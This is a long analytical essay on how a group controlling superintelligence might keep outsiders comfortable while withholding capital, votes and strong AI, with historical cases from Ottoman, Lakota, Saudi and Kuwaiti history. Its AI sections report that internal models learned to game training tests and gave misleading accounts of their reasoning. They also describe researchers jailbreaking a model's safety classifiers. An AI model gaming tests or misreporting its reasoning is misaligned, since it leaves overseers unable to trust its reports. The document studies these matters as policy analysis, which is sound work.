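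Outsiders would lose more comfort from limits on organising than from any other restriction. The salt rumours suggest that a nervous censor will also remove harmless things that bring people together. A choir, a football league or a residents' association gives people friends, but it also gives them leaders, a membership list and practice at acting together. Controllers could allow small groups and break up large ones, or allow any group whose conversations AI could monitor. People would still have company, though they might speak less freely. They might also get used to this. Yang (2024) argues in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* that regimes keep public support partly by making censorship seem normal.

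### Capital

Money threatens the controllers if outsiders can use it to gain power. In the cheap-kindness calculation, everyone on Earth received $500,000. If just one person in a hundred pooled this money, they would have $40 trillion, more than four times what all American billionaires own today. They could buy land, factories and computers, or bribe somebody close to the controllers. The controllers would still be vastly richer, but a rival AI project might be dangerous without matching their wealth.

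The controllers could prevent outsiders from acquiring capital without reducing anyone's standard of living. Payments could expire at the end of each month, or shops could refuse them for anything that produces income. Outsiders could still eat well, travel and live in fine houses, but they would never accumulate anything the controllers couldn't cut off. They would lose the security of savings, the pleasure of building a business and the ability to leave something to their children.

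What people can do with a benefit therefore matters as much as how large it is.

| Benefit | How outsiders could gain influence from it | How controllers could limit that |
|---|---|---|
| Free goods and services | Very little | Stop supplying troublemakers |
| Monthly payment | Save it, pool it and buy capital | Make it expire or restrict purchases |
| Dividends from a fund | As with a monthly payment | Appoint the fund's managers |
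| Shares with votes | Vote on what the company does | Keep a majority of the votes |
| Land | Grow food, generate power, house machines | Limit plots and control the electricity |
| Computing power | Run their own AI or rent it to others | Keep the machines and refuse some uses |

Technology leaders have proposed several of these benefits. In a post quoted in Brown's *The Abundance Paradigm*, Elon Musk calls for a "universal high income" paid through cheques from the federal government. The cheques would give people plenty to spend but no claim on the machines.

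Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, funded a basic income trial that, according to TechSpot, paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. In May 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Has An Idea To Help Everyone* (Leow, 2024) explains that each citizen would receive a share of the processing power behind a leading AI model. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports that people could use, resell or donate their share, and that Altman compared it to owning part of the productivity.

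By April 2026 Altman had moved further away from cash payments. AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income* reposts an interview in which he says that a fixed payment won't give society what it really needs. He now prefers collective ownership. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, by Weeks, quotes him as saying this could be "in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies.

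That objection applies even to universal basic compute, which sounds like a real transfer of power. If people's shares of computing power sit in OpenAI's data centres and run OpenAI's model, the company can refuse any task it dislikes. People who can resell their shares get a second income, but to gain much power they would need to combine the shares, choose what to run on them, and stop the company from switching them off.

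The most advanced plans offer indirect ownership. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* quotes its suggestion that the returns could go directly to citizens. The Algorithm, a newsletter from *MIT Technology Review*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Altman has also discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Musk said he intended to give every American child one share in SpaceX next year, as Mint's *Safety net cue* reports. According to Blaze Media's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), Anthropic would add another 2% each time it grew by 50%, and might spend the money on charities or payments to particular groups.

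These plans could make many people richer, but someone who holds 5% can't outvote the holders of the other 95%, and people who receive money from a fund don't necessarily have any say in running it. Basic income also remains small. Wilkins notes in *Experts Growing Worried About World in Which AI Takes Your Job* that Ireland has made a payment of about $380 a week permanent, but only for artists.

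Even full ownership gives outsiders power only while the controllers respect it. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger thezvi, criticises forecasts that assume they will. Land with its own solar panels and computers is harder to take away than shares, because someone has to come and seize it. A group that really meant to share power would hand over assets like these.

### Votes

A vote is dangerous to controllers if it can remove them, take away their AI or change what the AI may do. They could withhold it openly by abolishing elections, or keep elections that can do none of these things. Voters might choose between approved candidates, settle only local questions, or take part in consultations like China's, where the government asks for criticism and decides how to respond. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs warn against judging a country's progress by its elections alone. They would look at how tightly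 the government controls the media and how hard it is to demonstrate safely.

Generous controllers could take away the vote without making anyone poorer. They could still learn from surveys and AI assistants which hospitals were failing and which houses people liked. But if they ignored a complaint about a polluted river, outsiders could not replace them with someone who would clean it up. Even comfort would therefore gradually reflect what the controllers thought people should want.

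A vote alone could not remove a ruler with an AI-run army, because no soldiers or officials would be left to desert him if he ignored the result. An election does help people coordinate. It shows each voter how many others want a change, and if the ruler cancels it or cheats, everyone learns at the same moment that he has broken the rules. But that knowledge would be much less useful to people whose cooperation the ruler no longer needed.

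Even a vote the controllers could ignore might make oppression harder. Controllers who wanted to think of themselves as benefactors would struggle to do so after 90% of the public had voted against them, and a controller who already had doubts might use the result to challenge the others. A united and shameless ruling group would lose nothing by ignoring the vote. For a vote to bind that group, the army would have to follow the election result over the controllers' orders. Human soldiers have sometimes done so, but an AI army would do so only if somebody had built it to.

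## Withholding access to strong AI

Strong AI is harder to withhold than weapons or votes because the same general system provides both comfort and power. An AI that can design a drug for a rare cancer can also design a poison, and one that teaches virology to medical students could teach it to a terrorist. An assistant good enough to run a hospital could help to run a rebellion, and any AI that writes excellent software can help to build better AI. If the controllers gave everyone the full system, people could use it to make weapons and develop better AI, but keeping it all for themselves would deprive people of the best doctors and teachers anyone has ever had.

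The ability to find software flaws in order to fix them is almost the same as the ability to find them in order to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The developers have since fixed the flaw, but an attacker could have used the same discovery to exploit it. Because the ability comes from general skill, a company can't easily remove it without making the model worse at other tasks.

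Controllers could avoid some of the security risk by giving outsiders finished products instead of access to strong AI. The controllers' own AI could invent medicines, plan houses and grow food, and patients could take the medicines without being able to design them. Outsiders would keep most material comforts, but advice, teaching and companionship require a conversation with something that knows a great deal and adapts to the person. Those conversations could reveal dangerous knowledge, since a student who asks why a vaccine works might then ask what would make it fail.

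### Ways to share the benefits and keep the capability

The most familiar method is to filter what a model will do. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation with Fable 5, stopped it from answering requests that looked dangerous, and passed those requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

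Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose people send an AI a billion requests a day, and one in 100,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 9,900 dangerous requests and miss 100, but it would also block about ten million harmless ones.

A company that did this would lose customers to its rivals, so it has a reason to make its filters more precise. Controllers would have no rivals, so they would have much less reason to do so. In the illustrative model above, they valued outsiders' comfort at 0.01. If imprecise filters reduced that comfort by 1%, the controllers would lose only 0.0001, and they would accept this loss whenever the filters cut their risk of losing power by more than one in 10,000.

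Filters also fail because users find "jailbreaks", phrasings that get past them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), probably no company can currently prevent all jailbreaks. Frightened controllers would therefore want to identify users as well as filter their requests.

Companies already vet users for this reason. Security professionals often need the abilities that the filters block, and since October Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered them three tiers of access.

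| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing tools for them | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

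An individual applicant must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want to carry out test attacks must also provide evidence of competence, and the US government helps review applications for the top tier. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic asks applicants for access about their skills and whether the owner of the system they want to test has agreed. Controllers could use a similar procedure to screen for loyalty. A doctor might get the full medical model as long as she stayed out of politics. She and other privileged outsiders would be less likely to side with everyone else because they could lose their access.

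Filtering and vetting both depend on hosting, which means the model runs on the company's computers and users only send requests and receive answers. Anthropic keeps data from conversations with Fable for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and detect attacks, including dangerous plans split into many innocent-looking requests. A host can also read everything and cut off any user, so hosted AI would give controllers a surveillance system that people used willingly for its good advice.

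Hosting a model no longer protects it once users have their own copy. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anybody with the weights and enough computers can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a company that publishes the weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that supporters like these "open-weight" models for the same reason, because no single company can control who uses them or how.

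A company can also keep its best model to itself. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. That explanation is ordinary, but writing code and generating data are both part of building the next model, so an internal model can help its owners get further ahead.

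A delay before release would matter much more if AI research sped up. If the public always got models six months late, and the internal models made research ten times faster, those six months would contain as much progress as five years do at today's pace.

### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 both companies and the US government denied people access to strong AI on security grounds. On April 7 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version generally available. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more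 organisations in more than 15 countries would join.

The case for this restriction was strong. People without access benefited too, because nearly everyone relies on software that the partners were repairing. The restriction also loosened within months. Fable 5 reached the public in June, and independent researchers can now apply for the lowest tier of the verification programme, which includes access to the Mythos models.

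Restricting access nevertheless gave Anthropic a new kind of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. A security firm's ability to compete now depends partly on which models it may use. OpenAI was running a similar system. A company can acquire this influence without seeking it, because it has to decide who is trustworthy.

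On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order applied to about 96% of humanity, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

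The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's filters and have it find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but if it is right, the order withheld almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

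Anthropic complained that the government's letter contained no details of the danger. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to follow a transparent and fair legal process. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports a similar complaint from investors and executives, who wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

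On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls completely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

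Excluding people will probably be easier next time. The order caused a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises businesses to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. With such controls, a government could cut off foreigners without angering American customers. A group controlling superintelligence would gain even more from precise exclusion, because it could punish one town or profession and leave everyone else comfortable.

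The public also couldn't tell whether security was the real reason for the June order. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by calling its own model too dangerous to release. Both views could be partly right. When a government keeps the details of a threat secret, outsiders can't check whether it is serious, exaggerated or invented.

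The people who lost access still had many ways to push back. They could switch to OpenAI's models or to older Anthropic models. Anthropic was already challenging the Pentagon's label in federal court and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors had a great deal of money at stake. European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Under these conditions, the restrictions lasted 18 days. Controllers who needed no customers, faced no independent courts and had no foreign rivals could keep their restrictions in place indefinitely. The episode is therefore much better evidence of how fast a government can withdraw AI than of how soon such controllers would restore access.

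Like Anthropic, OpenAI has restricted access to its models. Before the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

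In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a widening gap between what the companies' models can do and what humans can control. Mills reported that the strongest internal models had learned to game the tests used in training and to give misleading accounts of their reasoning (summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training them altogether. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions the compromise of offering companies and scientists narrower products instead of releasing the full models.

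These employees were worried that the AI would not obey anyone. Controllers with an obedient superintelligence wouldn't have that reason to withhold it, but they would still have the security fears described earlier. Whatever the reason, keeping models internal gives insiders stronger AI than everyone else. Daily Sabah, citing Axios, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. Mathematicians outside the leading companies had only weaker models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

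The public found out about this debate because people talked to a journalist. If AI did nearly all the research at such a company, there might be hardly anyone left to talk, and outsiders might never learn how far behind they were.

### Whether everyone could safely have strong AI

Even people with no wish to rule might think strong AI too dangerous to give to everyone. They argue that an AI that can do research could give its owner new kinds of weapons, or a better AI that could invent still more, whereas a gun gives its owner only a small and fixed amount of power. An attacker would need only one attack to work, so defenders would have to stop every kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

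A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose AI made ten new kinds of mass attack possible, and defenders had a 95% chance of being able to stop each one. If those chances were independent, defenders would have only about a 60% chance of being able to stop all ten. Somebody would probably try any attack that defenders couldn't stop. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people.

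The alternative is to catch attackers before they act. Monitors would have to know what people were doing with every powerful computer and every machine that could make chemicals or pathogens. As those machines became smaller and cheaper, monitoring would have to cover garages and kitchens. Whoever ran it could find and stop almost anyone, for any reason. A society that gave everyone strong AI to spread power might therefore have to concentrate power again to survive.

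Supporters of wide access reply that defenders' technology advances too. A weapon that could have threatened the whole world in 1950 might be a minor nuisance to a society with much better medicine and policing. If one person's AI designs a virus, another person's can design a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Governments with far larger AI systems could detect anyone trying to build something on the scale of a nuclear weapon. On this view, a small group would never catch up with everyone else combined, and ordinary people would mostly use AI to look after themselves and stand up to local abuses. Supporters also think concentrated power is the more certain danger, since rulers who answer to nobody have often mistreated people.

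This reply depends on how much time the defenders have. A virus that starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days infects 100 million people in about 60 days. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to produce billions of doses and somebody would have to deliver them. Defences already in place, such as air filters in public buildings and good masks in every home, would help much more and work even against a virus nobody had seen before.

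The evidence from hacking in 2026 partly supports each side. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found flaws so quickly that the slow part is now verifying them, telling the right people and installing the fixes. Attackers don't have to do any of that, so giving everyone the model in April would probably have favoured them. In the longer run, defenders may well have the advantage, because a flaw usually stays fixed and developers can have AI check new software before anyone uses it.

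There is less public evidence about biology. Fable 5 also blocks some high-risk biology requests, but an attacker with good instructions would still need materials and laboratory skills. Defenders have a harder job too, because immunizing eight billion people takes much longer than sending out a software update. A long head start for defenders therefore makes more sense in biology than in hacking, and the filters on biological questions may have to last longer.

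In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine propose hardening the world against AI misuse first, so that nobody has to centralise control. If a city could withstand an engineered virus or a cyberattack, its government would have a much weaker security reason to decide who may use strong AI. The sums spent so far are small compared with the damage. Anthropic puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at around $500 billion a year. It has committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds $35 million for securing open-source software. Together, these come to about 0.03% of one year's damage.

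Hardening would also remove only one of the controllers' fears, that of catastrophic misuse. Clean air in every building wouldn't protect them from someone who used strong AI to build a rival system or organise a revolt. They might therefore keep withholding AI even after losing their most respectable argument for doing so.

Some options fall between total surveillance and none. Automatic monitors could check for a few specific things, such as whether anyone in a building is making a dangerous pathogen, and delete everything else they recorded. Several organisations that distrust one another could each hold part of the key to the system, so that none of them could use it alone. Or everyone could use the same hosted AI under restrictions that voters had chosen. People would still be unable to get help with a bioweapon, but no small group could quietly add criticism of the government to the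 restrictions.

Arrangements like these need somebody to guard the computers, and the guards might seize them. The controllers would also have to give up the final say. Such arrangements are therefore much more promising as a way to stop a small group from gaining control than as a request to a group that already has it.

### Open-weight models as a limit on withholding

Restricting access to a model doesn't withhold abilities that people can get elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings, so the June order couldn't have kept that particular ability from a foreigner with a copy and the computers to run it. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, says attempts to restrict software exports, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, have generally failed.

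We can't judge from one case how far open models lag behind in general, particularly since the flaws were minor. But Anthropic doesn't expect a long lead. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, keeping such a model from the public gives defenders a year at most, and the delay helps only if they use it to fix flaws.

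An open model could give outsiders private medical advice, legal advice and teaching, even if it were less capable than the controllers' AI. They could ask it to explain a new law or to give a second opinion on what the official assistant had said. It could also help them organise without the controllers reading their plans, so the controllers would have good reason to dislike it even if it were useless for making weapons.

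Companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to dislike open ones, which compete with them. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. OpenAI replies that it sees open source as part of "democratizing access". The companies may be right about the dangers and still profit from the rules, so their warnings need support from people who would gain nothing from those rules.

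A group that had already secured control could stop new open models. These keep up with closed models only because somebody pays to train them and then gives them away, and the group could forbid that or buy up the necessary chips. Weights that people had already downloaded would still work, but large models need expensive computers that use a lot of electricity and eventually break down. People who wanted a private AI to outlast such a ban would need spare chips and their own power supply as well as the weights.

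## Historical cases of people kept comfortable and powerless

Many rulers have fed, housed or paid people whom they refused any share of power, though none of these rulers had an obedient superintelligence. Ottoman sultans did this with their own brothers, the United States with the Lakota, the Gulf monarchies with their citizens, and Chinese officials with people they expected to cause trouble. These cases let us test two hypotheses. One is that rulers provide less when the threat shrinks, because they were providing mainly out of fear. The other is that comfortable captives stay dangerous because somebody else can use them.

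Four chosen cases can't show how often either of these things happens. Arrangements that ended in a coup or a massacre also leave more records than quiet ones, so such arrangements in general may have been more stable than they look.

| Case | Comfort | Power withheld | The rulers' fear | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman princes | Rooms, food and servants in the palace | Freedom to leave, troops, the throne | Rebels would make a prince sultan | From the early 1600s; two of the last three princes died violently in 1808 |
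| Lakota | Food, clothing, farm tools | Land, weapons, free movement | War with settlers | From about 1868; deep cuts before the killings of 1890, then full rations again for a time |
| Saudi citizens | Homes, wages, unemployment pay | Any vote that could limit the king | An uprising like Egypt's | Large increase in 2011; the monarchy still rules |
| Kuwaiti citizens | State jobs, housing, health care | An elected parliament, since 2024 | Critics and doubtful loyalties | Continues for most, but tens of thousands have lost citizenship |
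| Chinese welfare recipients | Small cash payments | Independent organisation | Local unrest | From around 2000; no known end |

### Ottoman princes in the palace

New Ottoman sultans used to protect their thrones by killing their brothers. When Mehmed III came to power in 1595, he had his nineteen half-brothers executed. His son Ahmed I, who ruled from 1603 to 1617, confined his brother Mustafa instead, according to EBSCO's *Reign of Sultan Ahmed I*. Confinement gradually became the usual practice, and the guarded apartments where princes were held became known as the *kafes*, or cage. A prince there lived in reasonable comfort, but guards watched him constantly and he got no practice at governing.

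Ottoman sultans confined their brothers instead of killing them only partly out of mercy. Killing every brother had several times brought the dynasty close to dying out, and the empire accepted only members of that family as sultan. The sultans therefore needed to keep some of their captives alive, whereas a group controlling superintelligence would have no such need to keep outsiders alive.

The same rule of succession made the captives dangerous, because rebels who wanted a new sultan had to find one in the palace. Mustafa became sultan when Ahmed died, lost the throne after three months, and returned to it in 1622 when rebels overthrew his successor. *Crisis and Rebellion in the Ottoman Empire* lists 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826, six of which deposed the sultan. That is about one uprising every eleven years and, on average, a 3% chance each year that rebels in the capital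 would depose the sultan.

Princes were also hard to isolate completely. *Between Tradition and Innovation* records that Selim III corresponded with Louis XVI of France before becoming sultan in 1789. Selim then built a new army and tried to marginalise the Janissaries, the empire's old infantry corps. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* treats this as the cause of his fall.

In May 1807 soldiers from the fortresses on the Bosporus killed a commander and marched on the city, and other troops and civilians joined them. Selim gave way almost at once, abolishing the new army and letting the rebels kill eleven statesmen. These concessions weakened him but did not make the rebels feel any safer, and they still insisted on replacing him with his cousin, who became Mustafa IV.

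Danacı-Yıldız (2008), in *III. Selim'in Katilleri* ("Selim III's Killers"), describes what followed. Selim lived in seclusion for fourteen months. On 28 July 1808 a powerful provincial commander, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, arrived at the palace with troops to put him back on the throne. Mustafa IV ordered the deaths of both Selim and his own brother Mahmud, which would have left Mustafa as the only heir, with nobody to replace him. His men killed Selim and threw the body into the courtyard. Mahmud hid in a bath furnace, survived, and became sultan the same day. In November, during another uprising, Mahmud had Mustafa killed. That left Mahmud as the only heir, and he ruled until he died in 1839.

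Selim had done nothing that day to deserve death. His cousin had been willing to house and feed him for over a year, but when a rescuer arrived, Selim became an intolerable danger to him within hours.

### Rations for the Lakota

The Lakota are the western branch of the people whom American officials called the Sioux. From about 1868 the US government fed many of them at agencies, the posts from which it ran the reservations. Francis Walker, who had recently run the federal office responsible for this policy, defended it on grounds of expense in *The Indian Question* (1874).

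By Walker's account, 20,000 Sioux came every five to seven days to collect flour and beef. Feeding them cost $1.5 million a year, or $75 a person. A war in 1864 against the Cheyenne, who numbered only about 4,000, had cost $30 million, enough to feed the Sioux for twenty years. A commission that included several generals calculated that the army had spent more than a million dollars for each person it killed. Walker thought that a war against all the potentially hostile tribes might cost nearly as much as the most expensive year of the Civil War.

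In his 1872 report as Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Walker admitted that the government spent most on the tribes that behaved worst and little on peaceful ones. He defended this by arguing that a man may hand a highwayman his whole purse to save his life and still give a deserving beggar only what he can spare.

Walker, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, also wrote openly in his 1872 report that the generosity was temporary. He expected railways to soon let the army move quickly and bring in settlers, and he wrote that the government would enforce its demands strictly on the tribes "when their power of resistance shall have departed". A chief who now believed that Washington fed him out of respect would soon have to hoe potatoes before he could eat. Walker predicted that within three years even the strongest hostile tribes would be helpless and dependent on the government's mercy. The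 first hypothesis was therefore close to official policy.

Rations made people more cautious. In 1874 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that George Custer had led an expedition through the heart of Sioux country without meeting resistance. The commissioner attributed this to the people at the agencies not wanting to swap their coffee, sugar and beef for the dangers of a campaign, and concluded that it was "cheaper to feed than to fight".

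Many Lakota had never settled at the agencies, and in June 1876 they and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn. The government had begun supplying food to avoid war, but in August Congress used it to take land. What became known as the "Sell or Starve" Act stopped all aid to the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills and their hunting rights (ABA Journal, 2021). The resulting agreement promised each person a pound and a half of beef a day, with flour and corn, until the Sioux could support themselves.

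Nelson Miles, the general who later commanded the troops in the region, described in the *1891 Annual Report of Major General Miles* how the army had taken the Lakota's weapons and horses. The army sold the war ponies and spent the proceeds on farm animals and tools. Many Lakota rearmed, but when crops failed they could not move away as thousands of white settlers did. An 1889 act of Congress divided the Great Sioux Reservation into separate pieces, and officials then also restricted travel between them, according to Indigenous America Calendar's *February 10, 1890*.

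Some officials did share a little power. The agent at Pine Ridge from 1879 to 1886 relied on Lakota police, courts and juries, and by his own account never needed a soldier on the reservation. His successors pushed aside the chiefs who had worked with him, and when trouble came in 1890 those chiefs felt little obligation to help.

At Pine Ridge the authorised supply of beef fell from 8.1 million pounds in 1886 to 4 million in 1889. By April 1890 the agency was handing out 44% of the monthly amount in the agreement. The real share was even lower, because that figure used the cattle's autumn weight, and they lost about a third of it over the winter. When the agent complained, officials in Washington replied that half rations all year were better than fuller rations that ran out. On the Yanktonnais reservation an officer saw people receive a week's food that was barely enough for two days.

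In 1889 federal commissioners persuaded a majority of Sioux men to give up about half of their remaining land, and assured them that signing would not affect their rations. The government cut the rations almost immediately afterward. The commissioners warned that it would now be impossible to convince the Sioux that the government hadn't lost interest in them once it had their land. American Horse, a chief who had signed, complained that "they took our land and cut down our allowances of food".

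Rations also shrank for more ordinary reasons. Congress voted less money and voted it late. A census at Rosebud, another Lakota agency, found that it had been receiving 2,700 rations too many. Many officials also believed that hunger would push people into farming, although much of the land was too dry for it. All of this could happen without anyone deciding that a weaker people deserved less food. But Congress would probably have paid on time if it had still dreaded a great Sioux war, and neglect is one way that provision can shrink as a threat fades.

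Hunger then helped bring the threat back. The Ghost Dance, a new religion, promised that dead ancestors and the buffalo would return and white people would disappear. A Lakota leader told one officer that people came to the dances partly because they were feasts, and that the dancing would stop if the government supplied enough food. General Brooke, whose findings Miles included, disagreed because other Lakota were just as hungry and stayed away. He blamed leaders who were using the dance to recruit young men. Hunger may still have made their recruiting easier.

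The Department of the Interior's *Letter from the Secretary of the Interior* records that in early December 1890 the Senate asked what weapons the people on the reservations had. On 5 December the Interior Department restored the Sioux to full rations, and the Commissioner of Indian Affairs later overspent the annual budget by $150,000 to maintain them. The help came too late to prevent a massacre. On 29 December the Seventh Cavalry killed more than 200 men, women and children while disarming a Lakota band at Wounded Knee Creek, according to *Accounts of the Wounded Knee Massacre (1890s)* (2025).

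The written agreement seems to have partly protected the Sioux afterwards. A later report by the Commissioner of Indian Affairs describes a general policy of reducing rations as far as practical, but treats the Sioux separately because their agreement fixed the amounts. But an official account on Access Genealogy describes orders to cut off every able-bodied person who had the opportunity to earn a living, and refers to recipients at Pine Ridge.

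The United States wanted Lakota land, so it had a reason to reopen every agreement with the Lakota. A group controlling superintelligence would have less reason to take anyone's home if it could build in deserts or in space. Congress also had to fund the Lakota's rations every year, and its members could win votes by cutting that spending. The controlling group would face neither budget nor electoral pressure, though it might still stop paying attention to the people who depended on it.

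### Saudi spending and Kuwaiti citizenship

Saudi Arabia's response to the Arab Spring is one of the clearest cases of rulers paying their citizens more because they were afraid. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, fell in February 2011 after weeks of protest. Days later Saudi Arabia announced benefits worth $10.7 billion for its citizens. The total reached $37 billion by the end of the month, and in March King Abdullah added $93 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *To Stave Off Arab Spring Revolts, Saudi Arabia and Fellow Gulf Countries*.

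The Saudi king set aside about $70 billion for 500,000 homes, gave government workers two extra months' pay, and promised the unemployed around $260 a month, according to The National's *Saudi king promises reforms, wage increases and anti-corruption panel*. The same set of decrees also gave money to the people who would have had to stop an uprising. The World (2016) lists 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, raises for all military officers, and $53 million for new offices for the religious police.

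Activists had instead demanded civil liberties, less corruption and limits on the king's power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), though protesters weren't openly calling for the royal family's overthrow. MEED's *Riyadh ramps up state spending* found that the government had neglected political reform in favour of spending. In the terms used earlier, the government provided ordinary public goods but withheld coordination goods.

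The kingdom stayed mostly quiet, but we can't credit the money alone. Security forces filled the streets, and the king praised them for preventing planned protests, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits* (2011). People also feared what might happen if protests took place. Saudi Arabia is weaker evidence for the other half of the first hypothesis, that benefits fall once a threat passes, because the state's income depends heavily on the price of oil. Cuts in a quiet year might only mean that oil had become cheaper.

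Kuwaitis had more political power to lose, because they elected a National Assembly that could challenge ministers. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. The government then began withdrawing citizenship en masse. The total had passed 12,000 by mid-December 2024, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Revokes 12,000 Citizenships in Three Months*, and 50,000 by August 2025, according to Women Journalists Without Chains' *Kuwait’s Citizenship Revocation Crisis*.

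The Newsroom Initiative, which tracks decrees in the official gazette, has the most detailed count of citizenship revocations in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites the Initiative's figure of 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, about 4.6% of citizens. ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) cites an academic's estimate that 250,000 to 300,000 people are affected when spouses, children and grandchildren are included. The higher figure would be about one in five Kuwaitis.

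Other counts are lower. That same April, bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) put the total at "more than 50,000" since September 2024, and the Gulf Centre for Human Rights (GCHR) notes that there is no official total. The withdrawals have continued. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) covers an October group that included the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports 33 cases on 6 December.

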